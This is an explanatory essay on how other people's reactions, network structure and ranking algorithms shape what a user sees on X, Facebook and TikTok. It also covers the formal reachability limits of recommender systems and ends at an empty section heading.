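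These figures show how strong the illusion can become, but they are little guide to how often it occurs. The links were real, but the researchers decided who had the trait. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (2026) proves that in a broad class of random networks, if opinions are distributed at random, the chance that most people are under the illusion falls towards zero as the network grows. On social platforms, opinions may often not be distributed at random, since people with large followings are hardly a random sample of the public.

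Frequent posters could distort the picture further. Lerman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the people Twitter users follow post more often than the users do. A chronological feed would preserve this imbalance, because an account that posts ten times a day takes up ten times as much space as one that posts once. Ranking may reduce the imbalance, as X's penalty for repeated authors does, or increase it by favouring posts that attract replies. In either case, Ana can inspect the list of accounts she follows, but she cannot tell from it how common a view is among everyone else.

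### How visible reactions change what people choose

Other people's reactions affect which posts Ana sees. They can also affect what she does with those posts, because most platforms display the number of likes. This is hard to establish from an ordinary feed, where a post may have many likes simply because it is good. Two experiments separated the influence of other people's reactions from the quality of the item.

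For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs for free. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw no information about others' choices, and divided the rest among eight separate "worlds". Participants in each world saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world offered the same songs and started with no downloads, so song quality could not explain any differences between worlds.

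Downloads were more unequal in the worlds with visible counts than in the independent group, and the same song could succeed in one world and fail in another. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect, since the songs the independent group liked best rarely did badly and those it liked least rarely did well.

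The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about half of the participants each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds with visible counts listed them in one column, with the most downloaded at the top. Ranking the songs this way made success more unequal and less predictable. The second arrangement is closer to a feed, where other people's reactions appear beside each item and also help determine the order. But a feed gives each person their own order, and its posts often come from people the reader already knows, so the effect may not be the same size there.

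Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested a much smaller intervention in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). On a news site where users voted comments up or down, they randomly gave new comments a single false vote or none. Over five months, about 4,000 of the 101,281 comments in the experiment received a false upvote and about 2,000 a false downvote. The site did not order comments by popularity, so a higher score could not move a comment up the page.

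The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untreated comment. This advantage accumulated, and the comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. A false downvote drew some further downvotes but had no lasting effect, because other users added enough upvotes to correct it. The upward effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics or general news.

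Together, the experiments suggest that a person's like may partly reflect the earlier likes they saw, as well as their own taste. If people with tastes similar to Ana's liked a post partly because a few early viewers had, the model still uses their likes as evidence of what she would like. She may then see the post because of chance reactions by a few people she has never met.

### Whether following settles the matter

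Someone might reply that Ana agreed to all this when she chose whom to follow. She can unfollow any account that brings her things she does not want, and X's multiplier gives her choice real weight in the ranking. People often choose a source without knowing what it will offer. They subscribe to a newspaper, for example, because they want its editors to find things they would not have thought to ask for.

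The reply is right about the account, but following it does not show X which of its future posts Ana wants, and she cannot control how other people will respond to them. Unlike newspaper subscribers, who all receive the same edition, two people who follow the same accounts on X can see different posts from them, depending on how people with similar histories have reacted.

Some benefits of following also depend on what the other person decides. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that in July 2026, X began to boost posts from "mutuals", accounts that follow each other. If Ana follows an old friend, the friend's posts get this boost only if the friend follows her back. By December, according to Mick, a predicted reply between mutuals had a weight of 20.

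Suppose Ana follows a cycling club for its route maps. The club posts twenty times a week, and her feed has room for three of those posts. People with histories like hers rarely reply to the maps but argue at length under posts about helmet laws. The model therefore predicts that she will reply to the helmet posts too, and those posts fill the three places. She can unfollow the club to avoid them, but then Thunder will no longer supply the maps either.

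## How much of a person's exposure others determine

Ana cannot tell from her feed how much of it other people decided, because she cannot compare it with the one she would have seen if people with similar histories had replied to the route maps instead of the helmet posts. Researchers try to separate the effects of a person's own actions, their network and the ranking, either by changing one part of the system or by recording which posts drop out at each stage. The ranking is often the easiest part to change, because some platforms let users switch to a chronological feed.

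### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between "Following", a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and "For you", a ranked feed that also included posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this setting to run a randomized experiment without the company's cooperation. The polling firm YouGov recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer, and surveyed them before and after. In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys.

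Before the experiment, 76% of them (3,759 people) used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% (1,206 people) used the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers compared those who moved to the other feed with those who stayed, so they could test the switch in both directions.

Some participants (784 at the start and 599 at the end) also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. These recordings directly measured how ranking changes what the same person sees.

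| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |
| Posts from news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The two feeds differ most in how many likes their posts have. Part of this gap exists because posts that X places high in many feeds collect more likes as a result. Even so, a person who switched to the ranked feed saw mostly popular posts instead of mostly obscure ones, and lost more than half of the posts from news organizations.

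People who moved to the ranked feed ended up with somewhat more conservative opinions than those who stayed on the chronological one. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The switch had no measurable effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other.

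Moving from the ranked to the chronological feed changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues found part of the explanation in the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Of those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative political activists. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological feed did not change the kinds of accounts they followed, and they kept the ones they had picked up while using the ranked feed.

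These follows changed the chronological feed too. The extension recorded both feeds, so the researchers could see the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked one. Those feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts, and 28% more by conservative activists, than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. The groups had not differed in this way at the start of the experiment.

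The 60% figure is uncertain because it comes from the small group who ran the extension at the end. The experiment also didn't move anyone onto the ranked feed and then off it again. The case for persistence instead combines results from two different groups. People who switched the algorithm on followed new accounts, and people who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed.

A rival explanation is that the two groups differed from the outset. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, whereas most people on the ranked feed may have kept the default. The chronological group was slightly older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They concede that they could not rule out unmeasured differences. A stronger wish for control, for example, might lead someone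 to choose a chronological feed and also affect how they react to a ranked one.

The results also apply to a limited group. Opinions changed mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. About 85% of participants reported sticking to their assigned feed all or most of the time. All of them already used X regularly, so the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm would affect a newcomer, as the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

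### What "just turn it off" leaves in place

Switching to a chronological feed, a common suggestion for people who dislike ranked ones, can change what they see. On X, study participants who switched saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news organizations and fewer from liberal activists. But switching affects only the order of posts and the posts from accounts a person does not follow. The list of followed accounts stays the same, and the ranked feed may have introduced the person to many of them.

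Suppose Ana uses X's ranked feed for three years and follows forty accounts she found there. X showed her those accounts partly because people with similar histories had reacted to them. When she switches to the chronological feed, those people's current reactions no longer affect the order of the posts she sees, but their past reactions still affect whose posts she sees. To undo that, she would have to go through the accounts she follows and decide which ones she would have wanted anyway.

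People may not want to unfollow accounts they found through a ranked feed. Following an account is a deliberate act, and someone who discovers a good cycling club this way has no reason to drop it because of how they found it. Whether keeping such accounts is a loss of control depends on whether people would still choose them if they thought about it, which Gauthier and colleagues did not ask.

Persistence also complicates research. Many audits use the chronological feed to represent a person's own choices and attribute any difference between it and the ranked feed to the algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) uses this method but warns that ranking gradually shapes the chronological feed too, since people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. A comparison made on a single day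 leaves out that part of the algorithm's influence.

X has since replaced the ranking system that these participants used, and its owner and the political situation also affect what the feed promotes. The conservative tilt and the size of the effects are therefore findings about the summer of 2023. People's tendency to keep following accounts they found through the feed is more likely to hold for later systems, because it requires only that a feed introduce people to new accounts and that people seldom unfollow them.

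### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

The first large attempt to separate network, ranking and personal choice followed news stories through Facebook between July 2014 and January 2015. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, studied 10.1 million US users who stated their political leaning on their profiles. They gave each of 226,000 news stories a political score by averaging the leanings of the people who shared it, and called a story "cross-cutting" for a user if it mainly circulated on the other side. They then calculated how common such stories were among those a person's friends shared, those that appeared on the person's screen, and those the person clicked on. *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), their companion article, gives these shares:

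| Cross-cutting share of news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If it came from randomly chosen users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

Friends made by far the largest difference for liberals, cutting the share by 22 percentage points, while ranking cut it by one. For conservatives, friends cut it by six points, clicks by four and ranking by one. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individuals' choices limited contact with opposing views more than the algorithm did.

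That conclusion depends on counting friends and clicks as the individual's own choices. A click comes after exposure, so it cannot explain why that item appeared. People do choose their friends, usually for reasons that have little to do with news, but the friends decide what to share. Much of the effect attributed to individual choice therefore comes from other people's choices.

The political mix is also a narrow measure of what ranking does. Friends shared these stories with the participants about 3.8 billion times, but only 903 million of those shares appeared in the participants' feeds. Ranking and how far people scrolled kept roughly three quarters of the shares out of sight, but hardly changed the balance between left and right.

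All three researchers had worked at Facebook, which funded the study. Only 9% of US users stated a political leaning on their profiles. The data were observational, so the ranking in the third row already reflected clicks like those in the fourth row.

### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers randomly assigned some users to different feeds. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and his coauthors studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom got chronological feeds from October to December. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023), this substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that political content and content from untrustworthy sources increased on both platforms,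 while uncivil content decreased on Facebook. The change had no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarization. Gauthier and colleagues recount a companion experiment in which researchers found that reshared posts amplified political news but had no detectable effect on opinions either.

Another experiment changed whose posts people saw. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what all active adult users in the United States saw. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

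For three months around the election, the researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants. These posts' share of views fell to 36.2%, while it stayed at 53.7% in the control group. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap. Posts from the other side filled only a small part, presumably because people's networks contain few opponents whose posts a ranking system could show. These participants also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. None of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed detectably.

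One reason large changes in exposure can leave attitudes unchanged is that little of what people see on Facebook is political. For the median user, political posts made up 6.9% of views, and about 55% of these came from like-minded sources. Like-minded political posts were thus roughly 4% of a typical feed, and removing a third of them takes away little more than 1% of what the person sees. This calculation is rough, and Nyhan and colleagues point out that posts on other subjects can also carry political cues. Still, it suggests that a large change to the feed can alter a person's political information only slightly.

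The participants had also used Facebook before the experiment began, and still had friends, television and other websites during it. If people form their views of the parties over many years, we shouldn't expect three months of a different feed to undo them. On X, party loyalty and affective polarization did not change either, but opinions on current issues, such as the investigations into Trump, did. People's views on those issues may be less settled.

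Finally, the experiments could have missed small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more, as large as the shift Gauthier and colleagues found on X. The two studies measured different attitudes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the null results from Facebook don't exclude effects slightly smaller than the one on X. The null results on attitudes also don't show that other people have little influence on exposure, because the chronological feed and the demotion of like-minded sources both greatly changed what participants saw.

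### How much a person's own behaviour explains

Evidence for the opposite view, that people largely make their own feeds, comes mainly from TikTok. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) uses viewing records that 347 people requested from the company and donated. The analysis covers the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 people who had seen at least that many.

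The researchers sorted the videos by whether they matched something the person had done. A video matched if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos and the person had liked that earlier video or watched it to the end. It also matched if it shared a creator with a recent video. A little over half of the videos matched.

Some matches happen by chance because popular hashtags appear on many videos. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled videos between users, and about 20% still matched. For automated accounts that watched, skipped and liked at random, 31% matched. Allowing for chance, Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that TikTok drew on people's own interests and actions for between 30% and 50% of the videos.

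They checked whether the matches were specific to each person by inserting a video at the same point in other people's timelines. On average, a video that matched one user's behaviour would have matched only about 17% of the other users, while one that did not match would also have failed to match 92% of them. A person's behaviour on TikTok is thus associated with a large and distinctive part of what they see.

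The remaining 50% to 70% does not measure other people's influence. Hashtags are a crude guide to content, so some of the unmatched videos may reflect interests the researchers could not detect. The matched videos also depend on other people. If Ana watches cycling videos to the end and TikTok shows her another one, her behaviour explains why it is about cycling, but other people's reactions may explain why she gets this cycling video out of thousands. If so, changing either her signals or theirs would have removed the recommendation, and in that sense it depends entirely on each.

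Researchers also disagree about which actions matter. Vombatkere and colleagues found that the quarter of users with the most matches had liked 14% of their videos, while the quarter with the fewest had liked 3%. Videos from accounts the person followed made up 30% of the first group's timelines and 2% of the second's. The researchers conclude that liking and following drive personalization most, in line with *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), a test with automated accounts. However, their definition of a match included likes and follows, so people who like and follow more would have more matches even if TikTok ignored both.

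*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) compared the videos TikTok showed people just before and just after they liked or shared one, and found little change. The liked video usually resembled the videos before it more than the ones after it, which suggests that people often like a video because TikTok has already been showing them similar ones. If so, likes are partly an effect of the feed, though researchers may count them as a cause of what it shows.

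*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests with automated accounts and found that many of the results reproduced poorly and soon went out of date. Watching videos made an account's recommendations differ slightly more from a control account's, by about 2% when the account watched at random, and longer watching had a stronger effect. Liking videos at random did not have this effect. However, the automated accounts used TikTok's website, where TikTok may ignore likes, so the test may understate the effect of likes in the app. If watch time is the stronger signal, people steer their feeds mostly by how long they watch, which they hardly think of as a choice.

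### Matching behaviour, unequal feeds

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, came closer to holding a person's own behaviour constant. In 323 week-long runs before and just after the 2024 presidential election, they gave each new automated account up to 400 videos to watch, either Democratic or Republican. The accounts then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended, more than 280,000 videos in total.

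Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content that favoured their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing side. The two sides' feeds should have mirrored each other if only an account's own behaviour mattered. Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking a party. Videos against the Democrats made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that Democratic accounts saw, while videos against the Republicans made up 5.8% of those that Republican accounts saw.

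The accounts' training cannot explain the difference, but other people's behavior might. Republican creators may have made more videos, or viewers may have reacted to them more strongly. To test the second possibility, the researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it relied only on visible measures of popularity, such as likes, comments and followers. The actual imbalance was larger than these models predicted. But the researchers could not see how long people watched or how TikTok weighs different signals, and they do not claim to know whether the cause is TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They could also classify only the videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations.

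### Ranked feeds and what people say they want

A feed could follow a person's own signals closely and still show them things they would rather not see, so several studies have compared feeds with what users say they want.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts from the ranked and the chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users. They showed each person both sets in random order and asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one. People rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political posts. The ranked feed contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side.

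Overall, Twitter's ranked feed served users' stated wishes about as well as the chronological feed or slightly better, but it fell short on politics. When the researchers reordered each person's roughly twenty posts by that person's own ratings, the resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked feed. The drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the person's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The survey covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

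*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of whom people follow from the effect of how X ranks posts. The researchers surveyed 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and societal security. A language model identified which of these values each post in their feeds expressed. The researchers ranked the values by importance to each person, by how often they appeared in posts from accounts the person followed, and by how much X's algorithm promoted posts expressing them. They then correlated the first ranking with each of the other two. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

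The average correlation was 0.302 for posts from followed accounts, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. It was −0.150 for promotion by the algorithm, which means that among posts from accounts the person followed, the algorithm picked those that expressed the person's values less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a second study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

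Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats, on average, replied to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like in the code Twitter published in 2023. Someone who argues with a post they detest may therefore be shown more posts like it.

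That account attributes the effect to the person's own behaviour, but the researchers also found signs of other people's influence. They compared the posts participants reacted to with those that drew the most reactions from everyone on X. X users' overall reactions matched participants' values less closely than participants' own likes and reposts did, and matched Republicans' values more closely than Democrats'. If a shared model is trained on all these reactions, a Democrat's feed could drift away from their values even if they never replied to anything.

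The data don't show which of these explanations is right. Only 149 participants supplied the 961 individual reactions, and Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the company had known angry replies were spreading such posts and had since changed the formula to favour predicted replies to friends. He said this reduced "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If so, X changed much of what people saw by adjusting a weight, without any user behaving differently.

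Two further studies confirm that what people engage with differs from what they say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feed to promote, and the resulting order of posts did not correlate with the order in their existing feed. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) likewise distinguished between news that draws reactions and news that an ideal feed would put first. Neither finding shows whether the gap comes from the person's own impulsive clicks, other people's clicks or the platform's choice of weights.

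### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies changes other people's signals while keeping one person's the same. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X changed the ranking for thousands of participants among many millions of users, so the pool of signals was practically identical for the treated and untreated groups. The TikTok audits varied what an account did but didn't change what other users did. Comparing ranked and chronological feeds shows what ranking adds, but it doesn't separate the effects of the person's history, other people's reactions and the company's weights.

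The closest evidence comes from work on measurement problems and unusual tastes. Brennan and colleagues found that when engineers changed a recommendation algorithm in some countries, people elsewhere also began to consume newer content. But they could only compare whole countries, and individuals there were free to change their own behaviour. Liu and colleagues made the right comparison by keeping a group of users fixed and training models with different additional people. However, they measured the accuracy of the recommendations on stored data, not how much of anyone's feed changed.

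A platform could combine the two approaches. It would recruit, say, 10,000 volunteers and freeze a copy of each person's history, settings and followed accounts. It would then train several copies of its ranking model with the same code and weights, varying only the data from other people. One copy would learn from a random half of all other users and another from the other half. A third would learn from a pool of the same size that excluded the thousand users most similar to each volunteer. In practice, this would mean training separate copies for groups of similar volunteers. The pools would need to be the same size because a model trained on less data gets worse regardless of whose data was left out.

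Every copy would rank the same posts for the same volunteers at the same moment. The volunteers would not see the rankings, so their behaviour could not change in response. The researchers would count how many of the posts near the top differed between copies. They would also need to train two copies on identical data to measure how much the rankings differ through randomness in training alone. Only differences beyond that level would count as the influence of other people.

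The same procedure could separate the routes by which others affect a feed. To measure the influence of a person's network, the platform would withhold reposts and replies by followed accounts and leave the trained model as it was. To measure the person's own influence, it would delete or replace part of the volunteer's history and leave everyone else's alone. Running these changes both separately and together is essential, because their effects may not simply add up. Suppose the experiment measured the share of cycling posts in Ana's feed, with these invented results:

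| | Others' signals unchanged | Others' signals changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's signals unchanged | 10% | 15% |
| Ana's signals changed | 30% | 60% |

The share rises by 50 percentage points when both change. Counting Ana's change first attributes 20 of those points (40%) to her, while counting the others' change first attributes 45 (90%) to her. Both calculations are correct, so no single percentage of her feed can be attributed to her. They differ because her new interest in cycling raises the share far more when the model has learned from other people's behaviour which cycling posts are worth showing.

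A second stage would have to show people the different feeds for several months, since people follow more accounts over time and creators adapt to what gets attention. Milli and colleagues note that the earlier experiments could not capture such changes in what people post. The platform would need to assign whole countries, or communities with few links between them, to each version, because people whose signals are pooled would otherwise affect each other's results.

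Outsiders can do little of this. They can run accounts that behave identically and watch their feeds diverge, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, but they cannot change the data from millions of other people used to train the model. Even at X, which publishes its ranking code, only the company could run the first stage.

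## What it means to control a recommendation

Even if a platform ran that experiment, the result would not settle how much control Ana has over her feed, because "control" can mean several things. *SteerEval* (2026), a study of recommenders that people can instruct in plain language, defines steerability as a user's ability to control a system's behaviour, and treats controllability and configurability as synonyms. This broad definition covers at least four different abilities.

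### Four kinds of control

Influence is the ability to change the feed at all. If someone watches three videos about sourdough and their feed is full of bread videos the next morning, they have influence, even if they didn't want that change.

Reach is the ability to get a particular item recommended. A listener has it if she could bring her friend's band into her recommendations by playing, liking or rating something.

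Exclusion is the ability to keep an unwanted item out of a feed. A person who has stopped gambling needs it to block betting tips, and even one tip a week may be too many.

Durability means that a choice keeps its effect when other people change their behaviour. A parent who spends an evening setting up a child's video feed wants it to stay that way, even if millions of other viewers start watching something new.

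A person can influence recommendations without having the other parts of control. Suppose Ana gives a jazz song five stars and hears more saxophone the next day. Her friend's band still never comes up, whatever she rates. A Christmas song she has rated poorly twice keeps returning, and by Friday she no longer hears saxophone because other jazz listeners have switched to different music.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, found a similar gap between influence and reach. Their software agents, which use a language model to decide what to click, tried to steer several recommender systems. Agents that began with a strong preference for the wrong kind of item reversed their recommendations after about nine rounds. But when the task was to find every item in a target category, the best method levelled off at about 55%, even with 200 rounds. After 20 rounds the agents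 had found 19.6% of the war films but only 6.8% of the film noir. An item that the agents missed might still have appeared after a different series of clicks, so researchers would have to look inside the model to prove that it was out of reach.

### When an item is reachable

Dean and colleagues call an item reachable for a user if some permitted change to that user's ratings would cause the system to recommend it. They look for the easiest such change:

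minimize cost(r; r_u) over all r in M(r_u), subject to i ∈ π(r)

Here r_u is the user's current list of ratings and r is a changed list. M(r_u) is the set of changed lists the system permits, and π(r) is the set of items it would recommend in response to r. The cost measures how far the new ratings are from the user's existing ones or, for newly rated items, from the ratings the system predicted. If no permitted list would get item i recommended, the problem has no solution and the item is unreachable.

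The researchers consider two kinds of permitted change. With history edits, people revise their past ratings. With reactions, the old ratings stay as they are and people rate a new batch of recommendations, which is closer to how most people use a feed.

Recourse is the percentage of unseen items that a particular user can reach. Availability is the percentage of items that at least one user can reach. An item can therefore be available even if a particular user cannot reach it.

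In matrix factorization, an item's score is the dot product of its vector and the user's, and a drawing of these vectors can show which items are available. Suppose a music service recommends one song at a time, and Ana hasn't heard four of its songs. A rock song lies at (1, 0), a jazz song at (0, 1), a ballad at (−1, −1), and song C, which mixes jazz and rock, at (0.6, 0.6). If Ana's vector is (1, 1), the first three songs score 1, 1 and −2. C scores 1.2, so the service recommends C.

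If the songs are pins on a board, a rubber band stretched around them encloses their convex hull, and the pins where the band bends are the hull's vertices. Dean and colleagues prove that when a system recommends a single item, the available items are exactly the vertices. C is a vertex because it lies just outside the straight line from the rock song to the jazz song. An item inside the band is a weighted average of the vertices, so for every possible user, its score is the same weighted average of their scores and cannot exceed the highest of them.

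Which available songs Ana can reach depends on which songs she can rate. Suppose she has rated only two songs, at (0.5, 0) and (0.8, 0). However she changes those ratings, the second number in her vector stays at zero. She gets the rock song if the first number is positive and the ballad if it is negative, but never the jazz song or C. If she could also rate a song at (0, 0.5), she could change the second number and reach all four.

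A user can reach every available item if they control as many independent ratings as the model has dimensions (the numbers in each vector). A model with 512 dimensions, for example, calls for 512 such ratings. Ratings are independent if none of the rated items' vectors can be built by combining the others, so rating a second, nearly identical song adds little. The proof assumes that ratings can be any number, so a five-star scale may give users less control.

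### The audit of 10,681 films

Dean and colleagues applied these ideas to MovieLens 10M, a dataset of about ten million ratings that 71,567 users gave to 10,681 films. They trained models with 16 to 512 dimensions. Checking every possible user vector would have taken too much computing, so for each film they tested only one hypothetical user, whose vector was identical to the film's, and checked whether the film would make that user's list.

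In the smallest model, which had 16 dimensions, roughly 60% of films passed, even with an allowance for users who had already seen up to 100 films. In the largest models, about 99% passed even when the list was short. These figures are lower bounds on the share of films available. A film that passes is certainly available, but one that fails may still be available to a user with a different vector, as one item is in the paper's two-dimensional illustration.

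The films that failed were less popular, with fewer ratings and lower average ratings. Popularity was not the only factor, since some films with the same number of ratings passed and others failed. If a system never recommends a film, few people will rate it, and it may be just as hard to reach in the next version of the model.

The researchers measured recourse for 100 users and only the 1,000 most-rated films, so the results look better than they would for the whole catalogue. Larger models gave the most recourse when people could edit a long history. Smaller models gave more when people could only react to five new films, because five ratings have more influence in 16 dimensions than in 512. A larger model can therefore let people reach more films but require them to do more to reach each one.

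Users also had slightly but consistently more recourse after rating five random films than after rating the five with the highest predicted ratings. Top predictions tend to resemble each other, so rating them probably moves a user's vector in fewer directions. If so, a feed that shows Ana only its top predictions also gives her fewer ways to correct it.

Newer models can have the same limits. Most neural recommenders still finish by multiplying a user vector and an item vector, as Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) note in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*. They prove that with n items and d dimensions, users can get at most n^min(K, 2d) different lists of length K. With a single dimension, only two rankings are possible, the popularity ranking and its reverse. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a related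 result for text search, that the dimension limits which sets of top results any query can return. Letting people describe what they want in words therefore doesn't remove the problem if the system turns those words into a single vector.

A combination of items can be unreachable even when each item is reachable on its own. Suppose the music service shows two songs instead of one, and Ana loves rock and jazz but can't stand song C, which mixes them. No user vector puts the rock song and the jazz song in the top two, because any vector that ranks both above the ballad also ranks C above at least one of them.

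Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, examined the 400 most popular films in MovieLens. They found that 89% of the films appeared as individual recommendations, but only 8.1% of the possible pairs appeared together as anyone's top two. Some of the missing pairs may be ones that nobody wanted. But when the researchers constructed an imaginary user for each pair who liked only those two films, most pairs still failed to appear together. The pairs that fail are mainly those that few other people like together. Guo and colleagues propose giving each user several vectors, one for each interest, which would solve the problem as long as each item can be recommended on its own.

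### When other people move the items

Dean and colleagues study a single round of recommendations, so they hold the item vectors fixed. In their analysis only Ana acts, whereas on a real service other people's ratings keep changing the item vectors.

Suppose they move only C, from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.4). C is now inside the triangle that the other three songs form. The table gives the scores for three possible versions of Ana's vector.

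| Ana's vector | Rock song | Jazz song | Ballad | C at (0.6, 0.6) | C at (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 | −1.8 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | −10 | 6 | 4 |

C comes first in every row in its old position but in none in its new one. No other vector would put C first, because its new position is a weighted average of the other three songs' positions, with weights of about 0.47 for the rock song, 0.47 for the jazz song and 0.07 for the ballad. At least one of those songs therefore always scores at least as high as C. The model can no longer represent a person who likes C best, so Ana could not make C her top recommendation even by rating every song in the catalogue.

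Other people can also make an item reachable again by moving it outwards. Ana can't bring C to the top while the other three songs remain candidates, but a list of two songs could include it. If the service never repeats a song, C becomes reachable once Ana has heard the rock song. In models that add a term for generally well-liked items, a high enough term can lift an item inside the triangle to the top, but that term also depends on everyone's ratings.

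Some services choose recommendations partly at random, giving items with higher scores better odds. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore calculate how high a user could raise the probability that an item is recommended. In the rule they study, an item's chance is proportional to e^(βs), where s is its score and β sets how strongly the system favours high scores. With C at (0.6, 0.6), Ana could push its chance as close to 100% as she liked, provided her ratings could be extreme enough. With C at (0.4, 0.4), she could raise it to at most about 29%, only slightly above the 25% it would have if the service picked one of the four songs uniformly at random.

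Randomness gives her some chance of hearing C, but she can't control when. In tests on MovieLens, Curmei and colleagues found that more random systems raised the average chance users could achieve of being recommended a film, while less random ones gave users' own actions a larger relative effect. In a neighbourhood model, the highest chance users could achieve for a film still correlated strongly with its average rating (0.94), so they could do little to overcome the bias towards well-liked films. With matrix factorization, the correlation was 0.57.

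They also show that a system can predict well without making items unreachable. In the example, the service could give each song a third number (1 for the rock and jazz songs, 0 for the ballad and about 1.3 for C) so that all four vectors have the same length. If every user's third number starts at 0, no prediction changes. But a listener whose ratings raised her third number far enough would get C. She would need at least three suitable ratings instead of two.

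### Several people acting at once

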